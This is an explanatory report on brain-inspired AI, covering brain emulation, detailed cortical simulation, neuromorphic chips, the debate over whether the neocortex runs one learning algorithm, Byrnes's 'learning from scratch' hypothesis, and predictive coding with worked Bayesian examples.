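# Brain-inspired AI: the neocortex, predictive inference and the safety of machines built on them

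## What a brain-inspired architecture is, and the parts of the brain it copies

Brain-inspired artificial intelligence covers a range of attempts to build machines that perceive, learn or plan by copying features of the brain. The idea is as old as AI research. Artificial neural networks, which consist of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections, began in the 1940s as simplified mathematical models of nerve cells. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of the field, gives the usual reason for looking to biology, which is that the brain is the only example of higher intelligence in nature.

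Much of the interest centres on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, where most perception, language and planning is learned. Deeper structures make a mammal hungry, frightened or protective of its young. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that if engineers copied only the neocortex, it could learn to predict its sensory input and so build a model of the world, but could do nothing else. Engineers would have to add the drives themselves, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to do that well.

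### Four projects under one name

The phrase "brain-inspired" covers work that has little in common. The survey *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts systems by whether they are modelled on the brain's physical structure or on human behaviour. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) lists several ways a model can be brain-like, including in its components, training and computational principles. For the question about drives, it is more useful to sort systems by what their builders set out to copy: an individual's brain, the biology of neurons in general, the brain's hardware, or the brain's method of learning.

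Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy an individual's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation, which need only match what the original does. An emulation must do so through the same internal causes, at whatever level of biological detail the builders choose. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

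*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web edition of the same work, sets minimum conditions for an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the junctions between neurons), distinguish types of cell and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. Researchers have come near these conditions only for very small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest complete wiring map, or connectome, so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and includes over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The largest volume of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre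 of visual cortex.

A wiring map is still far from a working copy of a brain. After the release of the male fly's connectome, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had overlearned a single piece of music and made little use of what the fly saw. The map records how many synapses join each pair of neurons, but it omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers have to guess those values or fit them to other data. In a 2024 *Nature* paper that Mineault describes, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron identical properties, scaled all the connections by a single constant and still obtained simple behaviours.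 The startup Eon Systems has since claimed to have joined a fly brain emulation to a virtual body. But according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had released only the brain model, which rests on Shiu's earlier paper, and not the new part.

The method also works better in flies than it would in mammals. Flies' wiring varies little from one fly to the next and determines much of what their circuits do, whereas in the mammalian cortex, as Mineault points out, much of this depends on learning. A map of a mammal's cortex would show the results of one animal's learning but not the rule that produced them.

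Detailed simulation copies the biology of neurons without trying to reproduce any individual's brain. In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo reported a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model divides each branching neuron into many compartments and tracks the flow of ions and the membrane voltage in each. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the 26 billion connections cannot be copied from any actual mouse. Researchers want to use the model to watch how damage from epilepsy or Alzheimer's disease spreads through a network.

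Larger simulations usually give up detail. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that earlier attempts, such as the European Union's Human Brain Project, largely failed. He also reports that a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that a network of pulsing model neurons can match the human cortex in size, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Zanichelli and colleagues note that earlier simulations near that scale used simplified neurons. Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, told *New Scientist* that simulating a network the size of a brain is not the same as simulating the brain.

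Neuromorphic chips copy the brain's hardware. An ordinary processor keeps its memory apart from its arithmetic and uses much of its energy moving data between them. A neuromorphic chip such as Intel's Loihi stores the strength of each connection next to the circuits that use it, and those circuits exchange brief pulses, much as neurons do. The main attraction of these chips is that they use little power. But such a chip could run either a copy of the cortex's learning method or a program with no counterpart in the brain, so it affects a brain-like machine's energy use more than its behaviour.

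The rest of this report is mainly about reimplementing the brain's algorithms, which means working out the procedure the brain uses to learn and plan, then writing it as software. The software need not simulate neurons. Byrnes calls one possible result "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that can do any intellectual work people can do and whose principles of learning and cognition are similar to the brain's.

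The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help to classify these projects. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the computational level (what problem the brain solves), the algorithmic level (what procedure and representations it uses) and the implementation level (what physical machinery it runs on). Detailed simulations and neuromorphic chips belong to the implementation level, while theories of how the cortex learns belong to the other two.

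The level matters because it affects what an engineer can leave out. A faithful emulation of a person would have that person's fears and prejudices. Mineault and colleagues warn that naively copying human neural architecture would reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths. They would rather select particular properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and they think this is easiest at the computational and algorithmic levels. They also see a danger in working only at those levels, because researchers cannot easily predict which biological details a safe system will need.

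### The parts of the brain

When a hungry rat comes upon a berry, light from the berry reaches the rat's retina, which sends a signal to the thalamus, a paired structure near the centre of the brain. The thalamus relays information to the neocortex from every sense except smell, and carries signals between cortical regions.

The neocortex recognises the berry and predicts what will happen if the rat approaches it. In humans it is a sheet two to four millimetres thick, with six layers numbered from the surface inwards. The layers differ in their cells and connections. Roughly speaking, layer 4 receives input from the thalamus, layers 2 and 3 send signals to other parts of the cortex, layer 5 to deeper structures, and layer 6 back to the thalamus. Several theories of cortical computation assign a separate job to each layer.

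The hippocampus, a curled structure at the inner edge of the cortex, stores memories of particular places and events, such as where a rat found berries yesterday. The basal ganglia, clusters of neurons beneath the cortex, help select which action an animal takes. The striatum, their main input area, receives signals from neurons that release dopamine. Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, explains in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that the responses of some of these neurons closely parallel reward-prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got.

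The rat wants the berry because of its hypothalamus, a small region below the thalamus that monitors the state of the body and produces drives such as hunger and thirst. Byrnes reports that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression and others that coordinate parenting. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps the rat breathing and controls many reflexes. It also has its own visual system, the superior colliculus, which reacts to movement and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

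Marblestone, following Byrnes, groups the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement) as parts that learn most of what they do during an animal's life. The hypothalamus and brainstem instead follow rules that evolution has largely fixed in advance. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the research company Numenta, draws a similar line between a "new brain" and an "old brain". The division is a hypothesis, and Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject it because they think the cortex has specialised abilities from the start.

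### Bayes' rule and the vocabulary of learning machines

Many theories of the neocortex treat perception as a guess about hidden causes. The eye receives only light, and the animal has to work out what reflected it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability from the eighteenth century, gives the correct way to revise such a guess. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

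Here P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

Suppose the rat hears a rustle in the grass. A fox is nearby on 2% of evenings, and when it is there the grass rustles 90% of the time. On evenings without a fox, the wind makes the same sound 10% of the time. The overall chance of a rustle is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.116. The probability of a fox, given the rustle, is therefore 0.018 / 0.116, or about 16%. A fox is still unlikely, because evenings without one are so common, but it is almost eight times as likely as before. Now suppose the rat also catches a scent that occurs on 80% of evenings with a fox and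 5% of evenings without. The 16% becomes the new prior, and the probability of a fox rises to about 75%. (This assumes that scent and sound are independent of each other once the presence or absence of the fox is settled.)

The figures in this example form a small generative model, a model of how hidden causes produce observations. It predicts a rustle on 11.6% of evenings, and Bayes' rule uses it in reverse to infer the probability of a fox from a rustle. P(E) is easy to calculate with one cause, but with thirty causes, each either present or absent, it becomes a sum over more than a billion combinations. An ordinary scene has far more than thirty causes, so anyone who claims the brain follows Bayes' rule has to explain what approximation it uses.

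Bayes' rule gives the probability that the fox is there, but the rat also needs a way to decide whether to run. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trying actions, receiving a numerical score and adjusting its behaviour to collect more over time. The rule that computes the score is called the reward function. In a chess program, it might award one point for a win. On Byrnes's account, an animal's reward function consists of innate drives, so pain lowers the score and, when the animal is hungry, food raises it.

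Byrnes illustrates the importance of this rule with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games. He argues that if its reward function always returned zero, it would make random moves forever. The comparison with a cortex is imperfect because MuZero's internal model learns to predict rewards and good moves, so without reward it would have almost nothing to learn. A copied neocortex could still learn by predicting its sensory input, and might end up with a detailed model of the world but no preference about what happens in it.

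Backpropagation is the standard method of training artificial neural networks. It starts from an error in the network's output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each connection contributed. The training program then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large neural network trained this way to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

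LLMs complicate the case for copying the brain. Marblestone recalls that researchers looked to neuroscience for guidance in the early years of modern deep learning. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013 borrowed from hippocampal memory and dopamine-based learning. By about 2020, many of these researchers had accepted what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with massive computing power and data beat hand-crafted designs. Opinions differ on how much LLMs themselves owe to neuroscience. *Bridging Brains and Machines* traces the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, to attention in human vision. Marblestone thinks the transformer owes little to the brain. He seems closer to the truth, because attention in this sense is a weighted average over pieces of text, and engineers first developed it to improve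 machine translation.

People who still want to copy the neocortex believe that the brain's learning algorithm is a route to general intelligence, even though LLMs have come so far without it. Some of them, Hawkins above all, also believe that engineers can copy the algorithm without the brain's drives. This second claim could be wrong even if the first is right, because a machine that learns as the cortex does may still need drives of some kind to do anything useful.

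## The claim that the neocortex runs one learning algorithm

In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. If each area learned in its own way, copying the neocortex would mean working out 180 learning procedures. Hawkins and others hope to need only one, largely because of Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University.

In the mid-1950s Mountcastle recorded from single cells in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells directly above and below one another responded to the same kind of stimulus, and the response changed abruptly about every half millimetre as he moved the electrode sideways. He called each vertical group a column. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, describes how physiologists applied the idea to many other areas and how Mountcastle eventually came to regard the column as the "elementary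 unit of organization" of the whole cortex. In a 1978 essay he proposed that columns everywhere process information in a similar way. On this view, a region handles sight or movement because of the nerve fibres that run into and out of it, not because of special machinery inside.

Hawkins called Mountcastle's essay "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience" and took it to mean that all cortical regions perform a common algorithm. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle wrote only of similar processing. The argument for copying the cortex needs Hawkins's stronger version. It holds that because the circuit looks much the same everywhere, every region runs the same learning algorithm, and that researchers therefore need to find only one. Either step could fail. Identical processors can run different programs, and an algorithm taken from the cortex might be of little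 use without the thalamus, hippocampus and striatum, which the cortex works with constantly.

### How alike the regions are

Early cell counts seemed to support Mountcastle. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* (2022) reports that anatomists counted 80 to 120 neurons in each cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide, across several areas and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, where they counted about 270.

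Later counts found much more variation. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013) reports that the number of neurons beneath a given area of human cortex varies three- to fourfold from place to place. The differences between species are larger. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives an average of 10,752 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex in the elephant, 80,064 in humans and 122,998 in the squirrel monkey.

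Cortical areas differ in the kinds of cells they contain as well as the number. In macaques and marmosets, the pyramidal cells of layer 3 have small, simple dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals) in the primary visual cortex, and larger, more elaborate ones in visual areas further forward. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted almost 24,000 cells from two distant areas of mouse cortex, one visual and one motor, by their active genes. They found nearly all the types of inhibitory neuron, which reduce the activity of neighbouring neurons, in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron in only one.

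These findings rule out a cortex built from identical columns, but hardly anyone believes in that. Even Hawkins, in a remark Byrnes quotes, accepts that regions vary and says the issue is how much they have in common. Engineers often train networks of different shapes and sizes with the same algorithm, and Byrnes thinks cortical regions differ in the same way. He compares their differences to those in hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training, such as how fast a network learns. He thinks someone who understood one area of the cortex well would be well on the way to understanding the rest. He may be right, but his reply makes uniformity hard to test. If every regional difference can be treated as a change of settings, anatomical evidence can't count against the hypothesis until someone specifies which differences would be too large.

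The column has held up less well than the general idea of uniformity. Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed fifty years of research and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe three kinds of difficulty. The first is that columns have no visible edges. Mountcastle later suggested that the real unit was a much thinner "minicolumn", whose cells connect more strongly up and down than sideways. But better methods showed that 90% of synapses link to neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn.

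Many areas also lack a columnar arrangement of responses. The primary auditory cortex, for instance, contains several maps of sound features, but these are often confined to particular layers. The last difficulty is that columns vary between and within species. Rats and squirrels have cells that respond to edges at particular angles, but these cells aren't grouped into columns as they are in cats and monkeys. Cats have whiskers but no "barrels", the clusters of cells that each serve one whisker in mice. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined lacked the columns that separate input from the two eyes, and in others these columns covered only part of the visual cortex, yet the monkeys' vision was intact.

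Columns are found in many mammals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) lists modular patterns in animals as distant from us as the echidna and the platypus. But if a monkey can see equally well with or without a set of columns, those columns probably don't do the computing.

Some researchers have therefore replaced the column with the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of neuron that has no fixed edges. In the usual diagram, layer 4 receives a weak signal from the thalamus and passes it to layers 2 and 3. Those layers exchange signals with layer 5, which sends output to layer 6 and to structures below the cortex. This is a better candidate for a common circuit, since it makes no claim about columns. But researchers worked out the diagram mainly from the visual cortex of cats, and Haueis and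 Margulies say it is still unknown whether the same wiring holds across mammals. Even the MICrONS project's detailed wiring map of mouse cortex covers only visual areas, so it cannot show whether motor or frontal regions share this wiring. Horton and Adams doubt that a common building block exists. They expect progress to come from describing the circuits of each area separately.

### Birds and the layered sheet

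Birds have no six-layered neocortex, but they have a pallium, the part of the forebrain from which the neocortex develops in mammals. Crows can nevertheless make tools and solve problems that many mammals cannot, so clever behaviour does not depend on a flat sheet with six layers.

The circuit might still matter. *The fractal brain* notes that birds seem to have column-like structures in two parts of the pallium, the Wulst and the dorsal ventricular ridge. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls. They found a repeating arrangement of fibres, some running across the tissue and others at right angles to them, much as in mammalian cortex. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice, and found that the corresponding neurons form at different times and in different places.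 They concluded that similar circuits had probably evolved more than once, rather than being inherited from a common ancestor and packed differently in birds and mammals.

This is mildly encouraging for engineers, because if birds and mammals separately evolved similar wiring, that wiring is probably useful and the details that differ are probably optional. Their circuits may still learn by different rules, which a map of the fibres would not reveal. The comparison also makes Hawkins's "new brain" seem less new, since every vertebrate has some kind of pallium.

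Byrnes makes a related argument by comparing parts of the mammalian brain. The six-layered neocortex shades into older, three-layered cortex through intermediate forms. He doubts this could happen if the two ran unrelated algorithms. Nobody could turn a list-sorting program into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes that each left a useful program, but one can shrink part of a neural network little by little and the network will still learn. The analogy is good, although gradual changes in anatomy might also come from the way chemical signals spread through a growing embryo, whatever the tissue later computes.

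### What happens when the input changes

The most striking evidence for a common algorithm comes from surgery on newborn ferrets. Surgeons diverted nerve fibres from the retina into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound, which then relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex. If each region's function depended only on its inputs, the auditory cortex should have learned to process vision.

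The rewired auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex to a considerable extent. Normal auditory cortex contains a map of the cochlea, the spiral organ in the inner ear, with sound frequencies laid out in order along one dimension. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the rewired cortex held a two-dimensional map of the retina. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found cells that responded to edges at particular angles. These cells were grouped by the angle they preferred, as in normal visual cortex, but the groups were less orderly than in a normal animal.

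A map of the retina in the auditory cortex does not prove that the animal sees with it. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested this in 2000 with ferrets in which they had rewired only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how they trained the ferrets to go one way when they heard a sound and the other way when a light reached the normal side of the brain. When the researchers then presented a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. If the signal had seemed like a sound because it arrived in auditory cortex, they would have gone the other way. In hamsters, similar surgery produced pathways that could guide visual behaviour even when the normal route from the eye to the visual cortex was missing.

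Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), however, reported in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that the surgery changed the connections between the auditory areas of the two hemispheres but not the projections from the thalamus to the cortex. Input shapes part of the circuit, and some other process, presumably under closer genetic control, fixes the rest. The ferret experiments also compare only two sensory areas with similar jobs, since both pick out patterns from an organised sheet of receptors. They tell us less about whether a region that plans movements could learn to see.

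In blind people, the visual cortex takes on work quite unlike vision. Brain scans show that it becomes active when people who have been blind since early life read Braille. This activity might be a side effect, so in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex briefly while blind volunteers identified letters by touch. The volunteers made more errors, and some reported that the dots felt distorted. The same pulses did not impair touch in sighted people. The visual cortex was therefore helping the blind volunteers to read. This is hard to explain if evolution equipped that area only for vision, but less so if the area is specialised for, say, fine spatial patterns from any sense.

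Hawkins makes two further arguments in his book *A Thousand Brains*, both about the human species as a whole. The first is that the human neocortex expanded greatly within a few million years. He thinks this was too little time for evolution to invent several new mental abilities, but enough to make more copies of a circuit that already worked. This is plausible, but evolution often copies a structure and then alters the copy, and other parts of the human brain, including the cerebellum and thalamus, grew as well.

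His other argument is that people can program computers and make ice cream, which natural selection cannot have prepared them to do. Byrnes adds quantum mechanics, which he can imagine eventually being discovered by a learning method built on simple principles, such as that things often consist of other things, but not by a mass of special-purpose tricks. These abilities are good evidence that some part of the brain learns very generally, but weaker evidence that the neocortex runs a single algorithm, because a handful of different learning algorithms working together might also be general enough to do physics.

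### Innate knowledge and the size of the genome

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker instead explain the mind in terms of innate, specialised abilities, which some compare to the tools on a Swiss army knife. Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computer models of human thought, takes a related view of children's learning. On these accounts, a child starts with at least a rough grasp of how objects and people behave, and builds on it. If parts of the cortex contain this knowledge at birth, a machine that copied only a general learning algorithm would lack it.

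One argument for this view is that particular abilities tend to occupy much the same places in different people's brains. Language, for instance, depends mostly on the left hemisphere in most people. But a uniform cortex would show the same pattern, provided the genome routes the same inputs to the same places in everyone. Location therefore does little to settle the question, which depends instead on what animals can do before they have had time to learn.

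The neuroscientist Tony Zador made the best-known version of that argument in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A spider can hunt soon after it hatches, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. Neither has had time to learn these skills by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the wiring through the genome. Yet the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each worth two bits, which comes to less than a gigabyte. Storing even one bit for each of the human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take more than 16,000 times as much space. Zador concludes that the genome must hold compact rules for wiring a brain, and that researchers should study those rules as well as how animals learn.

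The small size of the genome also gives some support to the single-algorithm claim, since one rule reused across the cortex takes up much less space than a separate rule for each area. Byrnes mainly objects that Zador treats the brain as one thing, when the unlearned skills might all belong to the brainstem. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run. If a foal's first steps depend on circuits outside the cortex, they are not evidence for or against innate skills in the cortex.

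### Learning from scratch

Byrnes believes in cortical uniformity but builds his theory on a weaker hypothesis, which he sets out in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). A part of the brain learns from scratch if its signals are no more useful to the animal than random ones until it has learned something. He thinks this is true of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, about 90% of the human brain by volume, but not of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

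The hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch does not require a single algorithm. Byrnes says the cortex could do so with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. But a single algorithm would support the hypothesis, because differences in what the cortex's regions have learned would then be the obvious explanation for how some come to process sound and others to plan.

The neocortex could learn from scratch without being a blank slate, because the genome can still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the settings in each region. Similarly, designers of convolutional networks, which are commonly used to recognise images, build in the assumption that useful patterns involve neighbouring pixels and can occur anywhere in the picture. A network's connections start out random, so it cannot recognise anything before training, but the assumption makes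 it learn much faster.

Byrnes thinks the brain's plasticity, its capacity to change, is different from learning from scratch, though people often cite the first as evidence of the second. For example, male rodents that keep winning fights become more aggressive because a connection in the hypothalamus strengthens with each win. This is plasticity, but the connection works much like a counter in a computer program, which stores one number for one purpose. A system that learns from scratch may adjust thousands or millions of connections, and generally does better with more of them.

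"Evolutionary pretraining" is a closer rival. Engineers often take a network that has learned one task and train it further on another. On this analogy, evolution gives each animal a cortex that can already do useful things, and experience refines it. Both accounts allow for a great deal of learning, but if evolution has pretrained the cortex, some of its signals should be useful from birth. If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a newborn does without having learned it must come from elsewhere, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus.

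Finding a useful behaviour that the cortex produces without learning would therefore refute him, but this is hard to do. Some of the behaviours may not be real. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborn babies imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and sceptics point out that babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Other behaviours may be learned, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. Even if a behaviour is real and unlearned, researchers have to show which part of the brain controls it. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that developmental psychologists have often attributed to the cortex what the brainstem does.

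A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that cells in the visual cortex already respond to edges at particular angles in animals whose eyelids researchers have kept shut since before they could see. The commenter asks why evolution would not give the cortex such a head start if it could. Byrnes allows that the cortex may learn before birth, and suggests that it could practise on the waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes open. This is possible, but it means that most of the obvious tests could not refute the hypothesis. A convincing refutation would need an animal whose cortex guides some useful behaviour at birth even though experimenters had blocked the earlier activity from which it might have learned. Edge-detecting cells alone would not be enough, because their signals may not help the animal until the rest of the cortex has learned to use them.

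Byrnes also argues from the brain's wiring. In the cerebellum, the hippocampus and many areas of the neocortex, large numbers of tiny neurons called granule cells mix incoming signals in many combinations, which makes similar patterns easier to tell apart. He thinks the mixing is random at a small scale, partly because the genome could hardly specify the connections of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of cells that do a similar job. If the mixing is random, whatever receives the mixed signals has to learn what they mean. The argument is strong for the cerebellum but weaker for the neocortex. There, according to the same commenter, the connections from layer 4 to the layers above follow regular patterns and neighbouring cells tend to carry similar signals.

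Byrnes says that most of his confidence comes from years of assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, trying to explain one fact after another about the brain and behaviour on that basis, and repeatedly finding explanations he likes. This is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but other people will find it hard to check. He does show that the hypothesis can accommodate more instinct than one might expect. For example, a songbird's brainstem might contain a standard for what a good song sounds like but no instructions for singing one. The bird could then learn to sing by trial and error, with the brainstem scoring its attempts, and we would still call the song innate.

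If the cortex learns from scratch, engineers would not have to reproduce the detail of an adult brain, because a machine could learn its own. They would have to copy the learning algorithm, or several of them, along with whatever regional wiring and settings matter. Byrnes expects the algorithm to be fairly simple and thinks engineers could take much of the rest from published neuroscience. He does not claim to know whether researchers will need five years or a hundred to understand it well enough.

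## Predictive coding as a theory of the cortex and a way to train networks

The evidence for cortical uniformity does not identify the cortex's learning algorithm. The best-known candidate is predictive coding, in which higher levels of the cortex send predictions down to lower levels. The lower levels subtract these predictions from the activity they receive and send only the difference, the prediction error, back up.

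People who discuss predictive coding often treat three independent claims as one. The Bayesian brain hypothesis is about behaviour, and holds that people and animals combine what they already know with what they sense roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Predictive coding in the strict sense is about mechanism, and holds that the cortex does this by passing predictions and errors between its levels. The third claim is about engineering, that passing errors like this is a good way to train artificial networks. A brain could behave in a Bayesian way without having cells that signal errors, and engineers could train useful networks by predictive coding even if the cortex works quite differently.

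### Rao and Ballard's model

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the model that most later work builds on. They wanted to explain endstopping, a property of many cells in the visual cortex. These cells respond strongly to a short bar at a particular angle, but weakly or not at all when the bar extends beyond their receptive field, the small patch of the scene that each cell normally responds to. Rao and Ballard suggested that the cells signal prediction errors, and that they respond less to a long bar because it is easier to predict than a short one.

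Their model is a hierarchy of levels above an image. Each level holds an estimate, r, a list of numbers that describe hidden causes such as edges. The level multiplies r by a table of connection strengths, U, to predict the activity at the level below, which for the lowest level is the image itself, I. Error units subtract the prediction from the actual activity and send the result, I − Ur, up to the level that made the prediction. The estimate then changes in whatever direction shrinks the error. Meanwhile the next level up sends down its own prediction of what r should be, r_td, and this pulls the estimate too. In the simplest version of the model,

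change in r ∝ (1/σ²) Uᵀ(I − Ur) + (1/σ_td²)(r_td − r)

where σ² and σ_td² are the variances of the noise at the two levels. Uᵀ is the same table of connections used in reverse, and it converts an error measured in pixels into a correction to the estimated causes. (The full rule has one more term, which discourages very high activity.) All the levels go through this cycle at once until their estimates stop changing. The connection strengths change more slowly. Each one moves in proportion to the error at one end multiplied by the activity at the other, so that similar images will produce smaller errors in future.

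The rule is easier to follow with a single number. Suppose the rat from the first section is judging the width of a berry. The berries it has met average 3 millimetres across, with a variance of 1, and its eyes now signal a width of 5. Call its estimate φ. The sensory error, 5 − φ, pushes the estimate up, and the prior error, φ − 3, pushes it down. Each error counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance:

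change in φ ∝ (5 − φ)/(sensory variance) − (φ − 3)/1

At dusk, when the rat sees poorly, the sensory variance might also be 1. The estimate starts at 3, where the upward push is 2 and there is no downward push. If it moves by a tenth of the net push each time, it goes to 3.2, then 3.36, then about 3.49, and eventually settles at 4, where both errors are 1 and cancel out. In daylight the sensory variance might be 0.25, which gives the sensory error a precision of 4. The estimate now settles at 4.6. The sensory error there is 0.4 and the prior error is 1.6, but they balance when weighted by their precisions, since 4 × 0.4 = 1 × 1.6.

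Bayes' rule gives the same answers. When the noise follows a bell curve, the most probable width is the average of the prior mean and the observation, weighted by their precisions, which is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 at dusk and (3 + 4 × 5)/5 = 4.6 in daylight. The rat's brain would only need to keep reducing the errors, without calculating the overall probability of the evidence, a sum that becomes unmanageable when there are many causes. The process produces a single estimate, which in more complicated cases can be good but not the best.

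Later versions of the theory use precision to explain attention and mental disorder. Bastos, Usrey and colleagues (2012), in *Canonical microcircuits for predictive coding*, treat attention as an increase in the gain of the cells that signal errors, which amounts to giving those errors more precision. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026) describes precision as central to predictive coding accounts of mental disorder, because it determines whether evidence or expectation dominates. For example, if the rat's brain wrongly set the sensory precision at 0.25, its estimate would settle at 3.4, close to what it expected before it looked. Some psychiatrists explain hallucinations in the same way, as expectation dominating evidence.

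Rao and Ballard trained a three-level network on patches of five photographs of natural scenes. After several thousand patches, the connections at the first level resembled detectors of edges and bars, much like those in real visual cortex. They then presented bars of different lengths. Of the 32 error units they examined, 28 were endstopped, meaning that their response to long bars was less than half their peak response. When they switched off the feedback from the second level, only five were still endstopped. Endstopping arises because a short line in a photograph is usually part of a longer one. The second level covers a wider area than the first, so when a bar runs across that whole area, the second level can predict the middle of the bar accurately, and little error remains. Error units also responded 85% less to a striped pattern when stripes at the same angle surrounded it.

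The researchers had not fitted the network to recordings from animals, so its resemblance to cells in the cat's visual cortex was impressive. *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities* later found endstopping in a much larger model, which had hundreds of thousands of units and was trained on thousands of images. But other mechanisms produce the same effects. Rao and Ballard themselves pointed out that they could rewrite their equations so that inhibition between neighbouring cells replaced some of the feedback. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) reproduced a wide range of these effects using a model that represents each image with as few active cells as possible. Endstopping is therefore consistent with predictive coding, but gives little reason to prefer it over other explanations.

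### Whether behaviour is Bayesian

The idea that perception is a kind of inference goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. One piece of evidence is that a shaded disc looks like a bump when its top is bright and like a dent when its bottom is bright, because people generally assume that light comes from above. *Neural Elements for Predictive Coding* (Shipp, 2016) explains many illusions as cases in which expectation has too much influence on what someone sees or hears.

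Experiments that measure how people weigh one source of information against another are better evidence than illusions. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by looking at it and touching it at the same time. They had already measured how reliable each person's judgments were with each sense alone, and used this to calculate how much weight each sense should get. When the visual display was made noisier, people relied more on touch, by about the amount Ernst and Banks had calculated. This is the same weighting by precision that moved the rat's estimate from 4 to 4.6.

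Critics object that a Bayesian account can be made to fit almost any behaviour, because researchers are free to choose the prior. If a rat judges a 5-millimetre berry to be 4 millimetres wide, a prior with a mean of 3 and the same variance as the sensory noise would explain the error, but so would a prior with a mean of zero and four times that variance, or any of infinitely many others. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many such explanations "just-so stories", complaining that researchers choose priors after seeing the data and seldom check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian model would do as well.

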